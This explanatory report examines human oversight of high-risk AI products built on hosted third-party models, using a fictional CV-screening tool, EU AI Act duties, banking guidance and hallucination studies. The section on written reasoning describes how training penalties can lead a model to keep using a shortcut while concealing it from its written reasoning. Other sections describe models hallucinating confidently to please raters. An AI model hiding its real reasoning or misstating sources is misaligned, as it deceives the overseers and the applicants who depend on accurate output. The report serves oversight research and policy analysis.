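# Human oversight of high-risk AI built on third-party models: hallucination, scope drift and behaviour changes after updates

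## Third-party AI models in high-risk uses, and what their users cannot see

Employers, hospitals, banks and public agencies now make many decisions about people with the help of AI systems built on third-party models. Most organisations cannot afford to train a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, so a software company rents access to one over the internet, builds a product around it and sells them the product. The organisation making the decision therefore knows little about the model that shaped it. Lawmakers and companies usually prescribe human oversight as the remedy, assigning people to monitor the AI system and intervene when it might do harm. How far those people can make up for the missing knowledge depends on what they don't know about the model.

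The model provider trains, hosts and updates the underlying general-purpose model. The system provider builds a product for a particular purpose on that model, and the deployer uses the product in its own work. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, calls both the model company and the product company a "provider", so the longer names help to keep them apart. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that builds a credit tool on a rented model for its own staff is both system provider and deployer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds the fine-tuner, a company that trains an existing model further on its own data and may legally become a model provider as a result.

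### One CV, from upload to shortlist

In a fictional example, an employer receives 1,000 job applications a month. Its recruiters use a product that summarises each CV in about 100 words, scores it from 0 to 100 for fit with the vacancy, and ranks the applicants. The company that sells the product has no language model of its own. It sends every CV to a model hosted by a larger company and pays by the amount of text.

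One of 200 applicants for a payroll job uploads a two-page PDF listing seven years of payroll work with two employers. The system provider's software extracts the text and places it in a prompt, the block of text that the model will process. The prompt also contains the employer's job description and the system provider's standing instructions on how to summarise and score applications. The software sends the prompt to the model provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), a connection by which one program calls another. Seconds later, the model returns a fluent summary that lists two years of payroll experience and gives the applicant a score of 58. The system provider's software ranks her 41st by score, and the recruiter opens the top 20 applications.

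| Step | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's file | The applicant | Applicant, deployer, system provider |
| Prompt | The system provider, apart from the job description | System provider and, on arrival, model provider; the deployer usually sees only its own job description |
| Hosted model | The model provider | Model provider only; the system provider sees what goes in and what comes out |
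| Summary and rank | The model provider's model generates the summary and score; the system provider's software sorts | System provider and deployer; the model provider sees the reply but not the ranking |
| Recruiter's decision | The deployer | Deployer; the applicant learns only the result |

The recruiter could find the mistake in a minute by opening the CV, but has no reason to open number 41. The system provider could check the prompt in its own records and confirm that it included all seven years, which would rule out the text extraction and point to the model. The provider could not trace the mistake any further. According to Schnurr (2026), *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a company that reaches a model through an API typically has no access to the supplier's logs. The supplier, in turn, may not know that its model is used in a high-risk product.

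### Four kinds of missing information

Opacity means a lack of access to a model's internals, training, documentation or change history. Some of these gaps matter more than others to someone who has to check CVs.

A model's internals are its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the calculations it performs with them for each prompt. Providers of closed models treat these internals as trade secrets. Even with a full copy of the weights, a recruiter would still not know why seven years became two. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in hiring.

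Training and test data are more directly relevant to the job. Suppose the employer recruits in Poland. If the training texts included few Polish CVs, or the model provider ran its tests mainly in English, the tool could make far more mistakes on Polish applications than its published scores indicate. The employer cannot inspect either set of data to check for these gaps.

The model provider often knows no more than anyone else about the model's limits in this particular use, such as how often it misstates dates of employment or undervalues a career break. The provider has never seen the recruitment tool's prompt or measured its errors on payroll CVs. Schnurr makes the general point that system providers know things about the application that their suppliers do not. Disclosure rules cannot reveal error rates that nobody has calculated, but the system provider and the employer can measure them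 by testing the tool on CVs whose contents they know.

The model provider does have the change history: it knows when it altered the model, or the filters and settings around it, and usually why. Without a notice, the system provider may not know there is anything to ask about. Schnurr therefore argues that a "push" arrangement, in which the supplier sends information unprompted, suits news of updates, while a "pull" arrangement, in which the customer asks for it, suits questions about a specific use or incident.

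### What counts as high-risk, and from when

In ordinary terms, a use is high-risk if it can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In EU law, it has to meet one of the tests in Article 6 of the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes. Under the first, the AI system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by a third party. Many medical devices qualify this way. Under the second, the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, credit, migration and employment. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the payroll applicant's case falls under Annex III.

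A system in an Annex III area is exempt from the high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, though DLA Piper notes that its provider must document that assessment and register the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system remains high-risk if the person between its output and the decision cannot in fact overturn the output.

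The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the Article 14 requirement that people be able to oversee them, do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use a 2026 recruitment tool, largely unaltered, in 2029 without any of the high-risk duties applying to it.

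Other jurisdictions regulate human review differently. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 focuses on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and gives the person affected a right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must comply with from 1 January 2027, cover hiring tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A human reviewer counts only if that person can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU model. It requires companies that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring tools, to provide for human supervision of it.

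### What model providers have to disclose

Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, ahead of those of system providers and deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, authorities can request the full technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. Companies that build on the model must receive enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal obligations, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duties towards authorities and companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

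That standard of "good understanding" is generous, but the minimum list behind it includes neither error rates nor differences between versions. The European Commission's *Annex XII* text covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, formats, licence and technical requirements for integration, along with the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated them. The maker of the recruitment tool could receive all of this and still learn nothing about how the model handles a date of employment.

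The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for showing compliance, turns these duties into a form that marks who receives each item. Builders get the names of the model's versions, its intended and restricted uses, and a general account of data sources and curation. Only authorities get the descriptions of the training process and of the data's main characteristics, such as language and geography, along with any measures for detecting bias in the data. An employer screening Polish CVs would want to know those characteristics. The form has no entry for evaluation results or a log of changes.

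Builders have some room to ask for more. Model providers that sign the Code promise to update the documentation when they update the model, and to keep old versions for ten years. They also promise to answer builders' requests for further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. A builder that sends a precise written question, such as whether the model provider has tested the extraction of dates from Polish documents, has a better claim to an answer than one that waits for the standard documentation. The model provider can still invoke trade secrets, or reply truthfully that it has run no such test.

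Article 25(4) goes further, but its application has been postponed until December 2027. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a high-risk system provider and a third party that supplies it with an AI model must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply. Breaches of this duty are subject to fines. If someone changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk, a related paragraph requires the original provider to pass on known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Until these rules apply, the maker of a recruitment tool has to bargain for such terms, and a small software company has little bargaining power with a model provider that has thousands of customers.

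Even after that date, the written agreement may not reach the right company. Many system providers buy access through a cloud service that hosts other companies' models, so they have no contract with the model provider. Schnurr proposes passing information down the chain of existing contracts, with duties under Article 25(4) only for suppliers in a direct contractual relationship concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, provided they did not knowingly accept such uses in practice. This is workable and spares suppliers that don't know where their services end up, but it would leave the recruitment tool's maker dependent on an intermediary that may know little more than the maker does. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a think tank, in a series with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft sells access to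 hosted models on a large scale, so it may have an interest in narrowing suppliers' duties.

### What they disclose in practice

Besides the legal documentation, many developers publish a model card or system card when they release a model, describing its intended uses, its test results and the risks they found. Teichmann describes model cards as feeding into the system provider's own documentation, and regards the AI Act as standardising that exchange. This is too optimistic about Annex XII, which does not list the benchmark results and known failure modes that a good model card contains. Even a candid card covers only the developer's tests. The recruitment tool's maker can learn from it that the model sometimes invents details, but not how often it will do so with the tool's own prompt and CVs.

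Public disclosure is also patchy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a mean of 41 for 13 companies in its December 2025 edition, down 17 points from the year before, though the accompanying paper puts the mean at 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found companies most opaque about training data, computing power, and what happens once people use the models.

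The drop is not a clean measure of growing secrecy, because the team changed the indicators that year and made several harder to meet. The scores also describe models that newer ones have since overtaken, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index counts only public disclosures, so a customer with a good contract may know more. Even so, a system provider choosing a model for a hiring product cannot assume that the better-known supplier is more forthcoming.

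### Three failures to watch for

Three kinds of failure are especially hard to manage from this position. Hallucination is output that states as fact something false or unsupported by the source the model was given, like the two years of experience in the payroll summary. Scope drift occurs when a system comes to be used, or to act, beyond its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions for which its makers specified and assessed it. An example is a manager using the recruitment scores to decide on promotions. Behaviour change occurs when a model responds differently to the same inputs after the provider alters the model or the way it serves it. For example, an update might move the payroll applicant from 41st place to 15th although neither her CV nor the job had changed.

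## Can human oversight make up for a model's opacity?

An employer that cannot look inside a model can still check its outputs, and the case for human oversight rests largely on that. Oversight can mean a recruiter glancing at a ranking or a team testing the tool every month, and the two differ greatly in what they can catch.

### What human oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity by which people keep the risks of using an AI system for a specific task acceptably low. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Because oversight must be deliberate, a recruiter who happens to notice a wrong date is not exercising it. Someone has to give her the task, train her for it and fit it into the organisation's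 work. The researchers judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so a signature on every file does not show that oversight is effective.

They also distinguish more and less ambitious forms of oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means finding inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy, the most demanding, means correcting bad outputs and leaving good ones alone well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. A handover would not have helped the payroll applicant, because the recruitment tool gave no sign that anything had gone wrong, so the employer needs at least error detection.

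Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into layers. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they do harm, as when a recruiter checks a summary against the CV and corrects any errors in the summary. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together and changing the system or the way people work with it. For example, an analyst at the system provider might notice that the tool often drops jobs from two-column CVs, and rewrite the prompt. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations, as when the employer's compliance officer reads applicants' complaints and orders a retest. Overseers in one layer can alert those in another, and one person can work in several. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each assume the other was checking.

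With a hosted model, these layers are split between companies. The recruiter works for the employer and the analyst works for the system provider. Retraining, one of the systemic interventions that Gaube and colleagues list, is the model provider's decision.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. It is particularly meant for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, and therefore supplements those requirements rather than replacing them.

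Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 26* text adds duties for the deployer. Some of these duties require information that an employer using a hosted model may not have.

| Duty | In the recruitment example | What the employer may lack |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a): understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing how often summaries misstate dates, and noticing when that changes | Error rates for this task, the make-up of the training data, notice of model updates |
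| 14(4)(b): stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Tracking how often recruiters depart from the ranking | Nothing about the model |
| 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 58 really differs from one of 61 | How much scores vary between identical runs, and the reasons behind a score |
| 14(4)(d): disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | Moving an applicant up the list | Nothing in order to act, though error rates would help in deciding when |
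| 14(4)(e): intervene, or stop the system safely | Suspending the tool and reading CVs by hand | Control of the hosted model: the employer can stop using it but cannot undo an update |
| 26(1): follow the instructions for use | Using the tool only for the vacancies and documents it suits | Instructions that reflect the current version of the model |
| 26(2): assign people with competence, training, authority and support | Teaching recruiters the tool's typical mistakes | A list of those mistakes, unless someone compiles one |
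| 26(4): ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative | Supplying accurate job descriptions | The languages and CV formats that the model handles badly |
| 26(5): monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use where it may present a risk | Spotting a run of wrongly rejected applicants | Notice of updates, and of similar trouble at other employers |
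| 26(6): keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Keeping summaries, scores and ranks | The model provider's logs, and often the full prompt |

The employer can override or stop the tool without knowing anything about the model, but understanding the tool's limits is harder without that knowledge. Article 14 requires the system provider to make that understanding possible, although the provider cannot see inside the model either. The provider can fill part of the gap by testing the tool, and it can also build in warnings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, which explains the purpose of Article 14, high-risk systems should include mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. For example, ordinary software could flag every summary whose years of experience don't match the dates in the CV, without access to the model.

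Two further duties depend on people rather than on information about the model. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. The payroll applicant is best placed to spot that seven years have become two in the summary, but the article entitles her only to learn that the employer uses such a system, not to see the summary.

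### The argument that oversight can compensate

The argument for relying on oversight is that a deployer need not see inside a model if people can catch and correct the harm that it would otherwise do. It needs four premises:

1. Visibility: dangerous failures show up in outputs or logs that the deployer can see.
2. Recognition: an overseer can recognise those failures in time.
3. Power: the overseer is able to correct the output or stop the system.
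4. Durability: the checks stay valid when the use or the model changes.

In the recruitment example, the tool's mistakes are less visible than they seem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool misstates employment dates in 3% of summaries, or 30 of the 1,000 applications a month. The recruiters open the top 20 CVs for each of five vacancies, 100 in all. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the recruiters open only three of the 30 affected files. A mistake that removes five years of an applicant's experience also lowers her ranking, so the most harmful mistakes are the least likely to be seen. The employer has both the CV and the summary for all 1,000 people, so it could find the other mistakes by comparing them. It can't check the scores this way, because no document shows that the payroll applicant deserved 75 instead of 58. If the tool tended to mark down career breaks, no single file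 would reveal it, and the employer might notice only by comparing several hundred.

The difficulty of recognising an automated system's errors is not new. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working effectively. She called this "an impossible task". A doctor faces this problem when checking a system that finds tumours too faint for doctors to see. A recruiter checking dates against a two-page CV is in a far better position because she can read the CV herself. She may still not do so, since people in trials of automation bias readily accept wrong output.

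Formal authority to override a system can also have little effect in practice. According to the EDPS, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Stopping a system altogether also requires staff to take over its work. At an assumed five minutes per CV, reading 1,000 applications a month by hand would take about 83 hours, so an employer without spare staff would find it hard to stop the system.

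A hosted model threatens the premise of durability most directly. Say the employer tests the tool in March on 200 CVs with known contents and finds six with wrong dates. If the provider updates the model in June, the 3% error rate describes a model the tool no longer uses, and recruiters who have learned to be careful with two-column CVs may be checking the wrong files. Much the same happens if a manager starts using the scores for promotions, since nobody tested them for that purpose.

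Oversight removes *v* × *r* × *p* of the errors, where *v* is the share of errors that are in files someone compares with the source, *r* is the share of those that the reviewer recognises, and *p* is the share of recognised errors that she has the time, authority and will to correct. Suppose *r* is 70% and *p* is 90%, figures that are again invented. If recruiters check only the top 20 CVs per vacancy, *v* is 0.1 and they correct 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 6.3%, of the 30 errors, which is about two. If the employer pays for someone to compare every summary with its CV, *v* rises to 1 and equally skilled reviewers correct 63%, or about 19.

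The employer needs nothing from the model provider to make that change, though eleven wrong summaries a month would still get through. Oversight can make up for a good deal of opacity on tasks where a person can check the output against a source, as long as *v*, *r* and *p* stay near the values the employer measured.

### What remains out of reach even if the premises hold

Even if all four premises hold and reviewers correct nearly every error, the employer would still struggle to predict where the next errors will occur. Its March test used mostly English CVs, so the result is a poor guide to Polish ones. It can test 100 Polish CVs too, but even if all 100 came out right, a true error rate of nearly 3% would remain statistically plausible. Someone also has to think of testing Polish CVs, which is easier if they know what languages the training texts covered.

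Diagnosing an error is harder still. A recruiter can restore the missing five years without knowing why the model dropped them, but the system provider's analyst wants to prevent the next case. The analyst can reword the prompt, run the same CVs again and see whether the errors become rarer. If they do, the new wording may have fixed the cause, or it may only have moved the errors to CVs outside the test.

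The employer and system provider may also be unable to establish who caused a failure, which matters a great deal if a rejected applicant sues. Suppose the system provider rewrites its prompt in the same week that the model provider changes a filter without notice, and wrong rejections rise. The system provider can restore the old prompt and repeat the test. If the errors persist, the new prompt probably did not cause them, but the system provider still cannot tell whether the cause was the filter, the model or a fault in how the model provider serves it.

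A model's opacity mostly hinders systemic oversight, since real-time reviewers can correct an output without knowing its cause. If providers disclosed more, a log of changes would settle many disputes about cause, and facts about the training data would make the model's behaviour easier to predict. Access to the weights would probably help an employer least.

### Objections to relying on overseers

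Some critics reject the whole approach. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on Ben Green's 2022 critique of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that there is no empirical evidence that they improve outcomes. He thinks the policies do damage, because they legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies escape accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

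This is a strong objection to any policy that stops at appointing a reviewer. It has less force against an employer that measures how many known errors its recruiters catch, which is the kind of evidence Green finds missing. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch, so an employer could formally comply and still be open to Green's objection.

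The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion by examining twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. Most of its objections undercut one of the four premises. Designers assume, for example, that a system will operate under the conditions they foresaw, that it will hand unusual cases to a person, that automation does not sway human judgment, and that operators have workable means of overriding it. They also assume that operators will have "fitting intentions", a condition that the premises can easily hide. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a government system compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the European Union paper, the employees who were supposed to review the notices had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but many processed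 notices without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Gaube and colleagues count willingness as part of an overseer's capability, and the power premise has to include it.

The EDPS paper collects failures, so it cannot show how often oversight succeeds, and some of its evidence is thin. Its account of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, cites a Medium blog post. The paper's general warning that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses" still holds, because an organisation that counts on its reviewers may skimp on testing. The alternative to an imperfect tool is often a recruiter who also misreads CVs when she has 200 to get through. That is a reason to compare error rates with and without the tool, but it doesn't show that adding a reviewer makes a badly tested tool acceptable.

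People and AI do not necessarily work well together. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and co-authors, in which human–AI combinations performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it otherwise. Oversight might still be worthwhile if it prevents rare disasters, even if it somewhat lowers average accuracy. For users of hosted models, though, the finding implies that each time the provider improves the model, a reviewer's corrections become more likely to do harm, even if her skill has not changed.

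Another complaint is that the overseer is there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas the human operator of an automated system protects the technology by absorbing the responsibility. Opacity makes this worse. When the payroll applicant complains, the file contains a recruiter's name and decision but no record of whether the model had changed the week before, so the recruiter cannot prove that the fault began elsewhere.

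Employers can reduce the problem by recording what each reviewer saw, how long they had and what they were allowed to change. Article 26 also helps somewhat by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support, but neither measure provides the missing evidence about the model.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean presenting a system as safe because it has a "human in the loop". They also point to a legal incentive: some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a nominal reviewer can remove a decision from their scope. Their paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common the practice is, but it offers a useful test, which is to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. A vendor could truthfully advertise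 that a recruiter reviews every shortlist the tool produces, even though she has no effect on the outcome for the 180 payroll applicants whose CVs she never opens.

### Can explanations or written reasoning replace transparency?

If nobody outside the model provider can inspect the model, the system provider could instead have it generate explanations of its outputs. The recruitment tool could print a short reason under each score, such as "limited payroll experience". Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the system provider could show this text to recruiters where the model provider makes it available.

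A clear explanation can still mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases came with machine-learning recommendations and various forms of explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to interpret, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. The experiment did not involve real patients or a modern language model, but a language model's explanations seem likely to mislead in the same way. The explanation "Limited payroll experience" fits a score of 58 so well that it discourages the recruiter from opening the CV, although it only repeats the original mistake.

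The European Union paper nonetheless recommends that systems give a clear rationale and a confidence score. The EDPS accepts that explanations help people understand routine decisions, but doubts that they reveal when a system cannot handle a case, which is when oversight matters most.

Written reasoning looks more promising because it seems to record how the model reached its answer. Its accuracy depends partly on how the provider trained the model. If the provider penalises the model in training for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, such as scoring a CV by its job titles alone, the model can learn either to stop using the shortcut or to keep using it without mentioning it. Some researchers advise against such penalties because of the second possibility.

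A customer who read only the reasoning would see fewer admitted shortcuts in either case, and could reasonably conclude that the model had become more careful. The provider has a reason to doubt this because it knows what it penalised in training, but the customer usually doesn't know that. Outsiders therefore need some transparency about training before they can rely on the reasoning.

Recruiters can still use what the model writes to find evidence. If a summary gives the page and line of the CV where "two years" came from, a reviewer can check the claim in seconds. Because she reads the CV itself, the check works even if the model has described its own workings incorrectly.

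### How bank supervisors treat models with secret workings

Banks had a version of this problem long before chatbots, because they buy credit-scoring and fraud-detection models whose makers keep the code secret. For 15 years the main US guidance was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology that a bank would have if it had built the model itself, but say the principles of model risk management still apply.

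They consider it sound practice for the bank or an outside party to validate the vendor's model, which means evaluating whether it performs as expected and what its limits are. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes, for example by checking predicted defaults against real ones. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this is mostly systemic oversight, and having clerks approve individual scores would not be enough on its own.

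The approach suits lending better than hiring. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, whereas an employer learns slowly and imprecisely how well its recruits perform. Neither finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. The employer can check summaries against CVs, but it has no outcome as clear as a default against which to test the scores.

The banking guidance is also a limited precedent. Supervisors do not criticise a bank solely for failing to follow it, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover a bank's use of a hosted language model to summarise loan applications, and the bank has to work out suitable controls through its general risk management.

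One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since addressed these systems. On 4 November 2026, it gave its bank examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its current term for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework suggests stricter controls and more direct human oversight where failure would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

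Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarises the forms of oversight examiners may consider. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A "human on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Banks may also adapt the scope and frequency of model checks to their reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. The framework sets no enforceable requirements and does not specify how much testing would be enough for a model that the provider can change at any time.

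One practice in the April guidance is easy to apply to hosted models, despite the footnote. When a bank has to use a model before validation is finished, the regulators suggest telling the relevant stakeholders about its limitations and choosing suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An employer with no evidence of how its tool handles Polish CVs could likewise leave them out of the automatic ranking and have recruiters read them in full until it has tested the tool on enough of them.

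## Hallucination: detecting false output without access to the model

Some researchers use the word "hallucination" for much more than false or unsupported statements. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also count flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus. Those are real faults in a chatbot, but a recruiter could hardly mark a CV summary right or wrong on them. The narrower definition covers three kinds of error:

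- Contradiction of the source: the CV lists seven years of payroll work and the summary gives two.
- Unsupported addition: the summary credits the applicant with advanced Excel skills, which the CV never mentions. She may well have them.
- False statement about the world: the summary adds that one of her former employers went bankrupt, when it is still trading.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) takes the distinction between faithfulness and factuality from an earlier survey. Output fails on faithfulness if it contradicts or adds to a supplied source, and on factuality if it is wrong about the world. The distinction matters in practice because an employer that holds the CV can check faithfulness against it alone, but would need outside research to check the bankruptcy claim.

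### Borderline cases in the recruitment tool

Suppose the summary lists an accounting degree that the CV doesn't mention. This is a hallucination even if the applicant has the degree, because nothing in the CV supports the claim. If she invented a degree and put it on her CV, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the CV, and comparing the two won't reveal the lie. The employer has to verify diplomas, as it would without AI.

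A reasonable inference is harder to classify. Her job title is "payroll team leader" and the summary reads "manages staff". Most recruiters would conclude the same, though some team leaders manage nobody. Strictly, the claim is unsupported because the summary presents an inference as a fact, while "probably manages staff, judging by her job title" would pass. A checker this strict will flag many harmless sentences, so the system provider should decide beforehand which inferences to allow.

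Small changes of emphasis cause similar trouble. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text saying that a beauty contestant "had a chance to claim the title". A summary that rewords the text makes it a "strong" chance and adds "as expected". Software that summarises by copying sentences from the source has less room for such embellishment. The recruitment tool could copy dates, job titles and qualifications word for word and use the model only for the connecting text.

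Omissions are the most awkward case. If the CV reads "payroll diploma, expected 2027" and the summary reads "payroll diploma", the summary falsely presents an unfinished course as a qualification. If the summary leaves out the diploma altogether, everything in it is true, but the applicant is still disadvantaged. This second omission is not a hallucination under the definition, and checking the summary's claims one by one will never reveal it. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports a benchmark on which the leading model with the highest share of correct claims covered only 46% of the relevant facts. An employer that measures only hallucination may therefore prefer a tool that omits relevant facts.

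### Why models still hallucinate

A language model learns to predict which words are likely to come next. "Two years of payroll experience" is a likely phrase in a CV summary, whatever the CV itself says. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more fluent and agreeable. Li and colleagues point out that this training does not directly reward truth and can reward a confident answer that pleases the rater.

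Supplying a model with documents does not always make its answers more factual. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed 800 answers by two older models, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, with and without retrieved passages. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and with them the share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts rated factual fell from 68% to 62%. Better searching and filtering raised average accuracy for all nine models in a later test, though the two strongest did no better than without retrieval. The recruitment tool avoids the search step by putting the whole CV in the prompt, but a tool that looked up the employer's pay grades or past vacancies would depend on it.

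### Current rates, and what they measure

Current models have no single hallucination rate, because developers measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that the new model made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. An employer can use the test to help choose between OpenAI's models, but not to estimate how often a model will make errors when processing CVs.

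Other tests ask factual questions without supplying documents, and the results depend heavily on how readily a model declines to answer instead of guessing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions in a multilingual test incorrectly and 55.2% with "unsure". Anthropic found that its later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

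The closest study to the recruitment tool's task is about radiology records. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on writing entries from simulated patient documents in October 2026. Without extra safeguards, the share of attempts with at least one serious error, such as a collapsed lung recorded on the wrong side, ranged from 7.3% (Sonnet 5.5) to 27.1% (GLM-5.3). The most common type of error was a claim that was more certain than its source or wrongly ruled something out. These rates are probably higher than in routine work, because the researchers planted a misleading document in nearly half of the cases. But the average was still 14.9% in the cases without one, so models released in 2026 make serious mistakes even when they have the right documents.

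### Comparing each claim with the source

The most direct check treats the summary as a list of claims and looks for each one in the CV:

1. Split the summary into single claims, such as "two years of payroll experience" and "payroll diploma".
2. Find the passage of the CV that bears on each claim.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Go through a list of facts that matter for the vacancy and check that the summary includes those that are in the CV.

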